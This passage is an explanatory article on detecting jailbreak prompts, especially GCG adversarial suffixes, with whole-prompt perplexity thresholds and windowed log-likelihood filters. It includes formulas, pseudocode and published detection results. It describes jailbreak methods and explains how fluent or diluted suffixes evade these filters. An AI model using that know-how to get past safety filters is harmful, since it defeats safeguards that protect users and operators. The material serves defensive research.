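# Detecting Unnatural Jailbreak Prompts with Perplexity Thresholds and Minimum Log-Likelihood Windows

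## Jailbreak prompts and the probability of text

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a large language model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini go through a stage of training called alignment, after which they usually respond to plainly harmful requests with a short apology instead of an answer. Alignment changes how a model behaves but not the text it learned from. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that this text includes harmful information. A successful jailbreak elicits harmful content that the model can still produce after alignment.

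One family of defences checks how a prompt's wording compares with ordinary text, regardless of what the prompt asks for. Some jailbreaks contain runs of characters that hardly anybody would type. A language model can calculate how improbable such a run is, and a filter can block the prompt if the probability is too low. The first such filters date from 2023, the same year as the attack they target.

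### Three kinds of jailbreak

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that make a model comply when appended to a request. Before then, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, which took patience and some ingenuity, and the results were brittle. GCG selects suffixes only to raise the probability that the model's reply begins by agreeing instead of refusing. Because it doesn't favor readable text, it will use a stray bracket or half a word as readily as an English phrase, and the suffixes look like random mixtures of symbols and words. In 2023, suffixes found on the open Vicuna models also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

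Attackers have little reason to make jailbreak prompts readable. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, contrast this with attacks on image classifiers, where researchers traditionally require the altered picture to look normal to a human. No human checks the prompts going into a chatbot, so attackers don't need to disguise them. A filter that scores how probable the text is gives attackers a reason to care about readability.

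Fluent suffixes come from an automated search that also keeps the text readable. Yi and colleagues describe several such methods, including AutoDAN, which weighs both readability and compliance as it builds the suffix. They report that its output can get past perplexity filters and transfers better to ChatGPT and GPT-4. It did less well against Llama-2-chat, a model with strong safety training, where its best success rate was 35%. Fluent attacks predate chat jailbreaks. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) cite work from 2020 that kept perplexity low while attacking programs that label parts of speech. They concede that their detector would be irrelevant to an attack whose text has the same perplexity as human writing.

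Natural-language jailbreaks consist entirely of ordinary sentences, which may be written by a person or a second language model. In what Yi and colleagues call scenario nesting, for instance, the prompt sets up a deceptive situation that makes the model more likely to help with something it would normally refuse. Such a prompt is dangerous because of its meaning and contains no odd string to detect.

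Some attackers encode a request in a cipher or in Base64, which turns text into long runs of letters and digits. The result looks like gibberish, but a fixed rule produces it rather than a search. Alon and Kamfonas suggest trying perplexity on such prompts but did not test it.

### How a language model scores text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words are usually single tokens, while rare or misspelled words break into several. In an example from Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, "undoubtedly" is one token and "beeaaaach" is several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for".

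People mostly use these probabilities to generate text, by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it. A filter uses them to evaluate existing text. It runs the prompt through a scoring model, which may or may not be the model it protects, and reads off the probability of each token the user sent. These probabilities depend heavily on word order. An earlier chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), compares "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" with the same twelve words shuffled. The words are all common, but a language model gives the shuffled sequence a far lower probability because few of its words are likely to follow the ones before them.

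Write the prompt as tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let $x_{<i}$ stand for everything before token $i$. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

This product is awkward to use directly. Each factor is at most 1, so it shrinks as the text grows, and a long prompt soon produces a number too small for a computer to store accurately. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and solves the storage problem. The log-likelihood of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability:

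$$\ell_i=\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A token's log-likelihood is zero if the model assigns it probability 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls. Surprisal is log-likelihood with its sign reversed, $s_i=-\ell_i$, so it is never negative and rises as the token becomes less probable.

Logarithms do nothing about length. A sum of log-likelihoods still falls with every token added, and a filter that used the sum would mostly catch people who write long prompts. The remedy is to average. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal:

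$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)=P(x_1,\dots,x_n)^{-1/n}$$

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity would be 50, however long the text was. A perplexity of 50 therefore means roughly that the model predicted the text as well as if there had been fifty equally likely tokens at each step.

Papers sometimes use the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the mean surprisal. Jain and colleagues set their threshold on log-perplexity. Their first formula for log-perplexity doesn't divide by the number of tokens, but their formula for the filter does.

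A small example is worth doing by hand. Jurafsky and Martin took 9,332 queries that people had put to a restaurant information system in Berkeley and estimated how often each word follows the one before. Their model is much cruder than a modern one, since it looks back only a single word, but the arithmetic is identical. For "i want english food", leaving off the end-of-sentence marker:

| Token | Probability | Log-likelihood | Surprisal |
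|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | −1.11 | 1.11 |
| english | 0.0011 | −6.81 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The log-likelihoods add up to −10.00. Dividing by four gives a mean of −2.50, so the perplexity is $\exp(2.50)$, or about 12.2. The four probabilities multiply to 0.0000454, and taking the fourth root of its inverse gives the same perplexity.

Replacing "english" with "chinese" raises the probability of the third word to 0.0065 and that of "food" to 0.52, and lowers the perplexity to 7.7. Both sentences are harmless requests for dinner, and the one about English food has the higher perplexity only because fewer people in Berkeley asked for it. Perplexity measures how typical a text is of what the model learned from and carries no information about what the writer intends.

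The example also shows how much a single token can weigh. "English" supplies about two thirds of the total surprisal, and the three easy words around it dilute it. A filter can limit the dilution by scoring a window, a run of $W$ consecutive tokens, instead of the whole text. With windows of two tokens the same sentence gives:

| Window | Mean log-likelihood | Mean surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
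| i want | −1.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| want english | −3.96 | 3.96 | 52.5 |
| english food | −3.75 | 3.75 | 42.6 |

Authors differ in which column they report, and the signs are easy to confuse. The middle row has the lowest mean log-likelihood, the highest mean surprisal and the highest perplexity. Surprisal is log-likelihood with the sign flipped, and perplexity is the exponential of mean surprisal, which preserves order, so all three measures pick out the same window. The minimum window score is the lowest mean log-likelihood of any window in a prompt, and a low score is suspicious. A rule that flags any perplexity above 1,000 is the same as one that flags any mean log-likelihood below about −6.9.

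Perplexity depends partly on how the first token is scored. That token has no text before it. Jurafsky and Martin's restaurant model therefore adds a start-of-sentence marker, whereas the GPT-2 code in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* leaves the first token unscored, so a text of $n$ tokens yields only $n-1$ log-likelihoods. The difference hardly matters in a long document but can matter in a five-word prompt. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Because perplexity is an average per token, a model that cuts the same sentence into more pieces can give it a different perplexity even if it predicts the sentence equally well. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer. For the same reason, a filter needs a new threshold when its scoring model changes.

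### Measuring a detector

Once a filter has a score and a threshold, it sorts prompts into flagged and unflagged, and researchers grade the result with a handful of standard measures. Recall is the share of attack prompts that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, through the formula

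$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

Recall, false positive rate and F1 describe a filter at one threshold. AUROC covers every possible threshold, so it is useful for comparing two scoring methods but doesn't show how either would perform at the threshold an operator picks. Google's *Classification*, a guide to these measures, recommends AUROC for comparisons only when the two classes are roughly the same size. Attacks on a chatbot are rare compared with ordinary use, and they made up less than 1% of the data that Alon and Kamfonas pooled. Alon and Kamfonas used F2, a variant of F1 that gives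 recall more weight than precision, because they considered missing a real attack worse than rejecting a harmless prompt.

### The assumption behind the filter

All of this rests on one assumption: under the scoring model, attack text is less probable than the text that users send.

There is good reason to believe that GCG prompts are improbable text. GPT-2, the older OpenAI model that Alon and Kamfonas used for scoring, was trained to lower its perplexity on text drawn mainly from web pages that people had selected for quality. GCG's search has no term for readability, so there is no reason to expect its prompts to resemble those pages. Hugging Face measures a perplexity between 16 and 20 for the large version of GPT-2 on a standard set of Wikipedia text, depending on how much preceding text the model gets. Alon and Kamfonas found that every GCG prompt they counted as a real attack scored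 above 200. The gap is wide, though the comparison is loose because encyclopedia articles are long and tidy and prompts are often neither.

The assumption also requires users' text to be probable, but people send chatbots a lot of text that doesn't resemble a well-edited web page. Alon and Kamfonas found raised perplexity in harmless prompts that contained programming code, mathematics, misspelled English or words from other languages, particularly when the prompts were only a few words long. Some of these prompts had perplexity ten times higher than that of the attacks.

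## Thresholding the perplexity of the whole prompt

The simplest filter computes one perplexity for the whole prompt and flags the prompt if it is above a threshold $T$:

$$\text{flag } x \quad\text{if}\quad \mathrm{PPL}(x) > T$$

The operator only has to choose $T$. The filter needs no training of its own and works the same way whichever model the attacker targets.

In a test by Jain and colleagues, this filter caught every GCG prompt from an attacker who had not adapted to it. It also let through every request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. This is the right result, since the requests contain no odd strings and the chat model is meant to refuse them. But AdvBench requests are tidy sentences, so this result is weak evidence about how the filter would treat ordinary users' prompts.

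### The 2023 experiment

Alon and Kamfonas ran a much larger test, with GPT-2 as the scoring model. They ran the published GCG code against the open model Vicuna-7B to generate 20 suffixes for each of 67 harmful requests. This took 50 hours on one A100 graphics processor and produced 1,407 attack prompts. (Twenty per request would be only 1,340. The total may also include the string from which each search started, since 21 per request gives exactly 1,407.) They added 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4. They classified prompts by intent rather than success, reasoning that an operator wants to find malicious users even when an attempt fails.

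For comparison they collected harmless prompts from seven sources:

| Source | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Tapir | 116,862 | instructions joined to their inputs |
| Open-Platypus | 24,926 | science and reasoning questions |
| SQuAD v2 | 11,873 | a fixed instruction, a passage and a question |
| Python code search | 10,000 | instructions about code |
| Puffin | 6,994 | the human side of conversations with GPT-4 |
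| BoolQ | 3,270 | a fixed instruction, a yes/no question and a passage |
| DocRED | 998 | passages of several sentences |

That makes 174,923 prompts, two thirds of them from Tapir. Only Puffin, 4% of the total, consists of messages people typed in conversation with a chatbot. Alon and Kamfonas assembled the SQuAD and BoolQ prompts by wrapping an instruction around a passage, and long passages of edited prose tend to have low perplexity. They acknowledge that data closer to real use would be better. These prompts are probably easier for a filter to handle than live traffic.

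Nearly 90% of the machine-generated attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. The main cluster began at about 400, with a few attacks between 200 and 400. A threshold in the hundreds would catch almost all of them, but some harmless prompts scored even higher, so no threshold could separate the two groups completely.

Thirty-three different one-word messages among the Puffin prompts, including "yes", "continue" and "thanks", had no perplexity. If the code doesn't score the first token, a one-token prompt has nothing to average and the program returns "not a number". In most programming languages, testing whether that value exceeds a threshold gives false, so the filter would accidentally do what an operator wants and let these messages through.

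### Two thresholds and a classifier

Alon and Kamfonas graded their detectors with F2. It belongs to a family of scores in which a number $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives F1. For $\beta=2$ the formula is easier to interpret in counts. If $C$ is the number of attacks caught, $M$ the number missed and $A$ the number of false alarms, then

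$$F_2=\frac{5C}{5C+4M+A}$$

In the denominator, one missed attack weighs as much as four false alarms.

They compared two fixed thresholds with a classifier that used the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The classifier was LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each one correcting errors left by the trees before it. A tree might first check whether perplexity is above some value and then whether the prompt is longer than some number of tokens. Together the trees can mark an irregular region of the perplexity–length plane as suspicious, whereas a fixed threshold can only split the plane along one straight line.

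Alon and Kamfonas put half of the attacks and 70% of the harmless prompts into the training set, and divided the rest equally between validation and testing. They tuned the classifier's cutoff on the validation set to maximize F2. On the test set the results were:

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
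| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The best single threshold for F2 was 997, which they rounded to 1,000.

The paper's text doesn't match its table of results on which prompts the classifier missed. The text attributes every miss to human-written jailbreaks, and the table does show that the classifier missed all 23 of those in the test set. But the table also shows that it missed four machine-generated GCG attacks and caught 355, so recall on those was still very high, at 98.9%.

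The F2 scores allow a rough estimate of false alarms. Without the human-written jailbreaks, the test set has 359 attacks. Nearly all GCG attacks had a perplexity above 400, so this estimate assumes that the lower threshold caught every one. An F2 of 87.0% then implies about 270 false alarms, or 1% of the roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. More than two in five of the flagged prompts would be harmless. Raising the threshold to 1,000 misses perhaps a tenth of the attacks but improves F2, so the number of false alarms must fall by more than four for every extra miss. For the classifier, the same arithmetic with four misses implies about one false alarm.

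These results depend heavily on which harmless prompts are in the test. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) chose harmless prompts to make the test as hard as possible for a perplexity threshold. They gathered 1,012 attacks from five automated methods, 200 of them from GCG and most of the others from methods that aim for fluency. They sampled 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities followed the same distribution as those of three of the fluent methods. Whole-prompt perplexity performed at chance, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models they tested. They designed the benchmark to produce this result, so it doesn't estimate how well the filter would work in deployment. It does show that the good separation in the 2023 experiment came partly from the choice of both harmless prompts and attacks.

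### Why short harmless prompts score high

The classifier beat the plain thresholds mainly because many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were very short. GCG prompts can't be that short, because each contains a complete request followed by a long suffix.

Short text has high perplexity even when it is well written. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) scored 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles with the large version of GPT-2. Perplexity varied enormously for texts under 25 tokens, most of which scored between 100 and 1,000, and became stable only above about 100 tokens. In one example, a ten-token sentence about the emperor Nero's wish to be popular had a perplexity of 188. When it was scored together with the preceding sentence, also about Nero, the perplexity of the combined text was 61.

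Perplexity is high in that example for two reasons. The model has little context at the start of a text, so it tends to assign the first few tokens low probability, and in a short text these tokens make up much of the average log-likelihood. A short text also has fewer predictable tokens to offset a single rare word.

People typing quickly into a chat box often misspell words and leave out full stops, and these small slips also raise perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 137. Adding a second "d" to the last word raises it to 1,045, which exceeds a threshold of 1,000. When Wang and colleagues removed the final punctuation mark from each text, mean perplexity rose from 169 to 280, and when they removed all punctuation it reached 690.

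A threshold on perplexity alone treats a misspelled four-word message and a 40-token attack the same way if both have a perplexity of 1,045. A classifier that also uses length can allow the short message and flag the attack.

### Why repetition scores as ordinary

GCG starts its search from a placeholder suffix of 20 exclamation marks separated by spaces. Some of the prompts that Alon and Kamfonas generated still had this placeholder, and all of these had a perplexity below 18. A request followed by 20 exclamation marks looks odd to a person, but GPT-2 gives it about the same perplexity as an encyclopedia article.

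Each exclamation mark makes the next one easier to predict. The first may be mildly surprising, but after several in a row the model assigns a high probability to another, so the remaining marks have a surprisal close to zero. Averaging these low values with those of the request lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt.

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, found the mechanism behind this in a small GPT-2 model. They took five passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, repeated each two to four times in a row, and had 100 people and GPT-2 predict the next word at various points. For one passage, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's accuracy fell from 0.87 on the first showing to 0.24 on the second, because people improved only a little while GPT-2 became almost perfect.

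Vaidya and colleagues traced the difference to induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which makes the model likely to predict that token again. In a run of exclamation marks, that token is always another exclamation mark. This behaviour appeared abruptly in the sixth of the model's twelve layers. Weakening long-range attention in that layer made the model's predictions on repeated text more like people's, which supports the explanation.

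Wang and colleagues tested how repeating tokens affects perplexity. Their Wikipedia texts had a mean perplexity of 412. Repeating the last token of each text once lowered the mean to 235, repeating it three times lowered it to 88, and twelve times to 35. When the last ten tokens were repeated twelve times, the mean was 4.8. Repetition also makes a text longer, which lowers perplexity by itself, but the mean would not fall so far unless the model assigned the added tokens high probabilities.

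Alon and Kamfonas did not count the exclamation-mark prompts as real attacks because the prompts had not worked in their tests. This is slightly inconsistent with their rule of judging prompts by intent, but it makes practical sense because an exact string match would catch the placeholder exclamation marks. A perplexity threshold would miss them because they are predictable, even though they are meaningless.

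### How averaging hides a suffix

Averaging corrects for length, but it also lets a long prompt conceal a short stretch of very improbable text.

Suppose a suffix of $m$ tokens has mean surprisal $b$, the ordinary text before it has mean surprisal $a$, and the whole prompt has $n$ tokens. Then

$$\ln\mathrm{PPL}=\frac{(n-m)\,a+m\,b}{n}=a+\frac{m}{n}(b-a)$$

The suffix adds to the log-perplexity only in proportion to its share of the prompt, $m/n$. In an invented example, ordinary text has an average surprisal of 3 (a perplexity of 20), and a 20-token suffix has an average surprisal of 8 (a perplexity of 2,981 on its own).

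| Ordinary tokens before the suffix | Mean surprisal of the prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2,981 |
| 20 | 5.50 | 245 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 46 |
| 400 | 3.24 | 25 |

The suffix is the same in every row. When it follows 20 ordinary tokens, the prompt has about twelve times the perplexity of ordinary text. When it follows 400, the prompt's perplexity is 25, close to the 20 the text would have without the suffix.

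Lowering the threshold would not help much. To catch the 400-token prompt, an operator would have to flag every prompt with a perplexity above about 24, and many harmless prompts score higher than that. The SQuAD prompts, for example, mostly fall between 10 and 90.

Real GCG suffixes are often less probable than the one in this example, which is why so many prompts in the 2023 experiment scored above 1,000. But those prompts were short, and a larger gap between $b$ and $a$ only delays the effect.

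### The length pattern and its origin

*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a LessWrong post written as a course project with help from Anthropic's Claude model, tested whether dilution explains the relation between perplexity and length in the 2023 data. It first repeated the measurements with GPT-2. The new perplexities for the human-written jailbreaks typically differed from the originals by 0.2%, and a sample of 2,000 SQuAD prompts gave a very similar plot. The GCG prompts came from a different collection, but those of up to about 60 tokens formed the same two clusters, with the placeholder prompts at low perplexity and the finished attacks at high perplexity.

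In both datasets, longer attacks had lower perplexity, and the attacks lay along a sloping line on a log-log plot of perplexity against length. The post explains this by the structure of the attacks, each of which is a request of variable length and low perplexity followed by a suffix of nearly constant length and very high perplexity. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the slope reflects a property of adversarial suffixes that a detector could learn.

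To test it, the author generated artificial data points from the length and perplexity of a request and a suffix. The request had a mean length of 14.5 tokens and a perplexity of about 10, and the suffix had a mean length of 28 tokens and a perplexity of about 25,000, with some random variation in each quantity. The perplexity of the whole prompt was then calculated from the average of the two log-perplexities, weighted by length. With the mean values, it is about 1,730, and making the request eight tokens longer lowers it to about 770. When plotted over the real attacks, the artificial points were often indistinguishable from them.

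The match was visual, and the model makes simplifying assumptions. It assumes that the request has no effect on how probable the suffix is, which the author calls a big assumption. The equivalent assumption fails for ordinary text. Averaging the two Nero sentences separately would predict a perplexity of about 107 for the pair, but GPT-2 gave 61, because the first sentence makes the second easier to predict. A GCG suffix is much less connected to the request before it, so the approximation is probably better there. The assumed perplexity of 10 for the request is also low for a sentence of 14 or 15 tokens, going by the Wikipedia results. The exercise therefore shows that averaging is enough to produce the pattern, but not that those four values are correct.

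The new collection also had much longer attacks, some of almost 2,000 tokens. The line was less steep among these, and the author treats them as a separate population. The averaging formula predicts some flattening even without this distinction. On logarithmic axes its slope is $-m(b-a)/n$, which gets shallower as $n$ grows. With the post's values, the slope is about −5 for a prompt of 42 tokens and about −0.5 for one of 400. Near 1,000 tokens, prompts with a finished suffix were hard to distinguish from those with the placeholder. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at once, but the author removed the excess from the beginning of longer prompts, so the signal was lost through averaging and not because the suffix was cut off.

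This changes how to interpret the classifier's 99.1%. Using length allowed it to accept short prompts despite their high perplexity and to flag longer attacks at a somewhat lower perplexity. Both adjustments correct for how averaging over tokens depends on prompt length. The classifier learned them from short requests with suffixes of nearly constant length, so an attack with a longer request would fall outside the region it had learned. Near 1,000 tokens, prompts with and without a working suffix have almost the same length and perplexity, so no classifier that uses only those two numbers can separate them.

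Length can have the opposite relationship to jailbreaks in a different dataset. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, long prompts with low perplexity were overwhelmingly harmless, but NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a feature of its NeMo Guardrails library, describes a rule that flags such prompts. The rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. Its default cutoff, 89.79, is the mean for a set of jailbreaks that NVIDIA drew from several public collections. At that cutoff, the rule catches 31.19% of those jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 7.44%. A GCG prompt with a perplexity of 1,000 would have to be almost 90,000 units long to be flagged.

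NVIDIA uses a separate rule for GCG that computes perplexity for the beginning and the end of a prompt instead of the whole, so ordinary text in the middle no longer dilutes a suffix at the end. The rule caught 49 of 50 GCG prompts, but this follows from the threshold, which NVIDIA set at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts. The false positive rate of 0.04% on the harmless set is more informative, because it shows that harmless prompts in that set rarely begin or end with text as improbable as a GCG string.

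## Scoring the least likely window

A windowed filter scores a prompt only by its least likely short stretch, so no amount of ordinary text elsewhere can dilute a suffix's low likelihood. NVIDIA's rule partly does this by checking the beginning and end of a prompt, but a moving window also covers the middle.

The least likely single token would be a poor guide, because harmless prompts often contain surprising tokens from surnames, typing errors and part numbers. In a GCG suffix, improbable tokens tend to follow one another. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this tendency by scoring neighbouring tokens together. Four tokens with surprisals of 10, 2, 2 and 2 have a mean surprisal of 4 and a perplexity of 55, while four tokens that each have a surprisal of 10 have a perplexity of about 22,000.

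### The algorithm

The filter works in six steps:

1. Cut the prompt into tokens with the scoring model's own tokenizer.
2. Run the scoring model once over the whole prompt.
3. Record the log-likelihood of each token, given everything before it.
4. Average the log-likelihoods over each window of $W$ consecutive tokens.
5. Keep the lowest average, which is the minimum window score.
6. Flag the prompt if that score is below the threshold.

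With a stride of 1, the minimum window score of a prompt of $n$ tokens is

$$m(x)=\min_{1\le j\le n-W+1}\;\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=j}^{j+W-1}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

and the filter flags $x$ if $m(x)<\tau$, where $\tau$ is a negative number. A larger stride $s$ restricts $j$ to the positions 1, $1+s$, $1+2s$ and so on.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) defines the same filter in terms of perplexity. The filter rejects a prompt if its highest window perplexity exceeds a threshold, which corresponds to $e^{-\tau}$. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the filter as refusing a prompt when its highest window log-likelihood exceeds the threshold. Taken literally, that rule would refuse the most ordinary text, but it works if "log-likelihood" means negative log-likelihood.

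In pseudocode, with a stride of 1:

```
tokens = tokenize(prompt)
ll     = log_likelihoods(tokens)       # one pass of the scoring model
n      = length(ll)

if n == 0: do not flag, and stop
if n < W:  W = n                       # short prompt: average what there is

total  = ll[1] + ... + ll[W]           # first window
lowest = total

for i = W+1 to n:
    total  = total + ll[i] - ll[i-W]   # add the new token, drop the oldest
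    lowest = min(lowest, total)

flag the prompt if lowest / W < threshold
```

One pass is enough because a language model produces a probability for the next token at every position. That pass accounts for nearly all of the computation. The running sum takes one addition and one subtraction per step, regardless of window size. All windows have the same length, so the program can compare totals and divide by $W$ only at the end.

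If a prompt is shorter than $W$, the pseudocode averages all its tokens, so a four-word message gets the same score as it would from a whole-prompt filter. Short text tends to have high perplexity under both methods. An operator could instead let such prompts through, since a complete request followed by a 20-token suffix is never shorter than $W$.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens with the log-likelihoods −2, −3, −1, −4, −2, −3, −9, −8, −10 and −7. The first six tokens are an ordinary request and the last four are a suffix. The numbers are invented, and a real suffix is usually longer. With $W=4$ and a stride of 1 there are seven windows:

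| Tokens | Log-likelihoods | Mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | −2, −3, −1, −4 | −2.5 | 12 |
| 2–5 | −3, −1, −4, −2 | −2.5 | 12 |
| 3–6 | −1, −4, −2, −3 | −2.5 | 12 |
| 4–7 | −4, −2, −3, −9 | −4.5 | 90 |
| 5–8 | −2, −3, −9, −8 | −5.5 | 245 |
| 6–9 | −3, −9, −8, −10 | −7.5 | 1,808 |
| 7–10 | −9, −8, −10, −7 | −8.5 | 4,915 |

The running sum for the third window is −10. For the fourth, the program adds −9 for the new token and subtracts the −1 for the token that drops out, which gives a sum of −18 and a mean of −4.5.

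The ten log-likelihoods add to −49, so the whole-prompt mean is −4.9 and the perplexity is about 134. The minimum window score is −8.5, which is a perplexity of about 4,900. A perplexity threshold of 1,000, equivalent to a mean log-likelihood of −6.9, would pass this prompt on its whole-prompt mean but flag it on its least likely window.

Adding 90 more ordinary tokens in front, each with a log-likelihood of −2.5, lowers the whole-prompt perplexity to about 15. The minimum window score is still −8.5, provided the extra text doesn't make the suffix easier to predict.

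Ten-token windows also detect the hypothetical 20-token suffix that whole-prompt averaging missed among 400 ordinary tokens. Two adjacent windows cover the suffix exactly, so their mean surprisals average to the suffix's mean of 8, and at least one of them must be 8 or higher. The highest window perplexity in the prompt is therefore at least e^8, or about 2,981.

Harmless prompts also score lower by their lowest window than by their overall mean. If $W$ divides the prompt's length exactly, the prompt splits into windows whose scores average to the overall mean, so the lowest can't be above it. An operator who switches to windows but keeps the old threshold will usually flag more harmless prompts, so the windowed filter needs a more lenient threshold.

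### The first test

The windowed filter comes from Jain and colleagues. They cut each prompt into contiguous, non-overlapping chunks of ten tokens and flagged the prompt if any chunk was too improbable. Each protected model scored its own input, so they called the method a self-perplexity filter.

The attacks appended GCG suffixes of 20 tokens to harmful requests. The search for these suffixes ran for 500 steps against two open models together, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and did not account for the filter in this test. The filter was tested on those two models and three others with six or seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

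| Model | Attack success without a filter | Attacks passing the whole-prompt filter | Attacks passing the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Rounded to the nearest percentage point, the windowed filter let through 0% of optimized suffixes on every model. The whole-prompt filter did the same except on ChatGLM, where it let through 1%.

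Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in the AdvBench requests without suffixes, so none of those requests could trigger the filter. A language model predicts each token only from the text before it, so adding a suffix at the end does not change the scores of earlier chunks, which already did not exceed the threshold. The filter must therefore have caught each prompt because of a chunk that contained part of the suffix. A 20-token suffix always contains at least one complete ten-token chunk, wherever the request ends.

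The suffixes made a real difference on Vicuna and Guanaco, which complied with only 5% and 31% of the requests without them. Falcon complied with 78% of the requests without a suffix and 70% with one, so the filter was blocking strings that weren't needed to get past Falcon's safety training. Most of the suffixes failed on ChatGLM and MPT. These success rates don't affect the detection rates, because Jain and colleagues counted every prompt with a suffix, whether or not the suffix worked.

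This basic test was too easy to show that windows improve detection. AdvBench requests are short, so a 20-token suffix makes up much of the prompt and raises the overall average by itself. The case for windows is strongest with long prompts, which the test did not include.

### Choosing a scoring model

An operator who runs the protected model can also use it to score prompts. The model has to process each prompt before it can reply, and the same pass yields the log-likelihoods, so the filter adds very little computation. But the large model then has to process even the prompts that the filter blocks, and the scores change whenever the operator updates the model. A company that rents a model over the internet may not have access to the log-likelihoods of its users' prompts.

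A small separate model avoids these problems, but the operator has to run a second program. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, and researchers still do. The perplexity filter in *SALLIE* (2026) uses the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is less than a fiftieth the size of the models that Jain and colleagues tested. This model runs quickly, and the operator can leave it unchanged for years while replacing the chat model behind it.

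*SALLIE* describes this filter as the detector of Jain and colleagues, but the filter differs from the original method by scoring with GPT-2 instead of the protected model and averaging over all tokens. A poor result for this baseline is weak evidence about how a windowed filter with a stronger scoring model would perform.

The scoring model can be much simpler than GPT-2. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it by counting how often the two occur together. Jurafsky and Martin's restaurant model is also a bigram model, but its counts come from 9,332 queries, while Boreiko and colleagues used about a trillion tokens. Their text comes from Dolma, a large open collection, and includes encyclopedia articles, books, scientific papers, Reddit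 posts, StackExchange questions and answers, web pages and computer code. They split it into tokens with the tokenizer of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

If $C(a,b)$ is the number of times token $b$ follows token $a$, and $C(a)$ is the number of times $a$ occurs, the obvious estimate of the probability is $C(a,b)/C(a)$. This gives a pair that never occurred a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, so one unusual typing error would be enough to flag a prompt. Boreiko and colleagues therefore add 1 to the count of every possible pair. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the estimate becomes

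$$p(b\mid a)=\frac{C(a,b)+1}{C(a)+V}$$

Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Suppose $a$ occurred a million times and $b$ followed it 5,000 times. The probability of $b$ after $a$ is 5,001/1,032,000, a surprisal of 5.3. If $b$ never followed $a$, the probability is 1/1,032,000 and the surprisal is 13.8. If $a$ occurred only ten times and $b$ never followed it, the surprisal is 10.4. It is lower because ten occurrences give little evidence about what can follow $a$.

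The filter moves a window of eight tokens through the prompt. The first token in the window has no predecessor there, so a window contains seven pairs and its perplexity is

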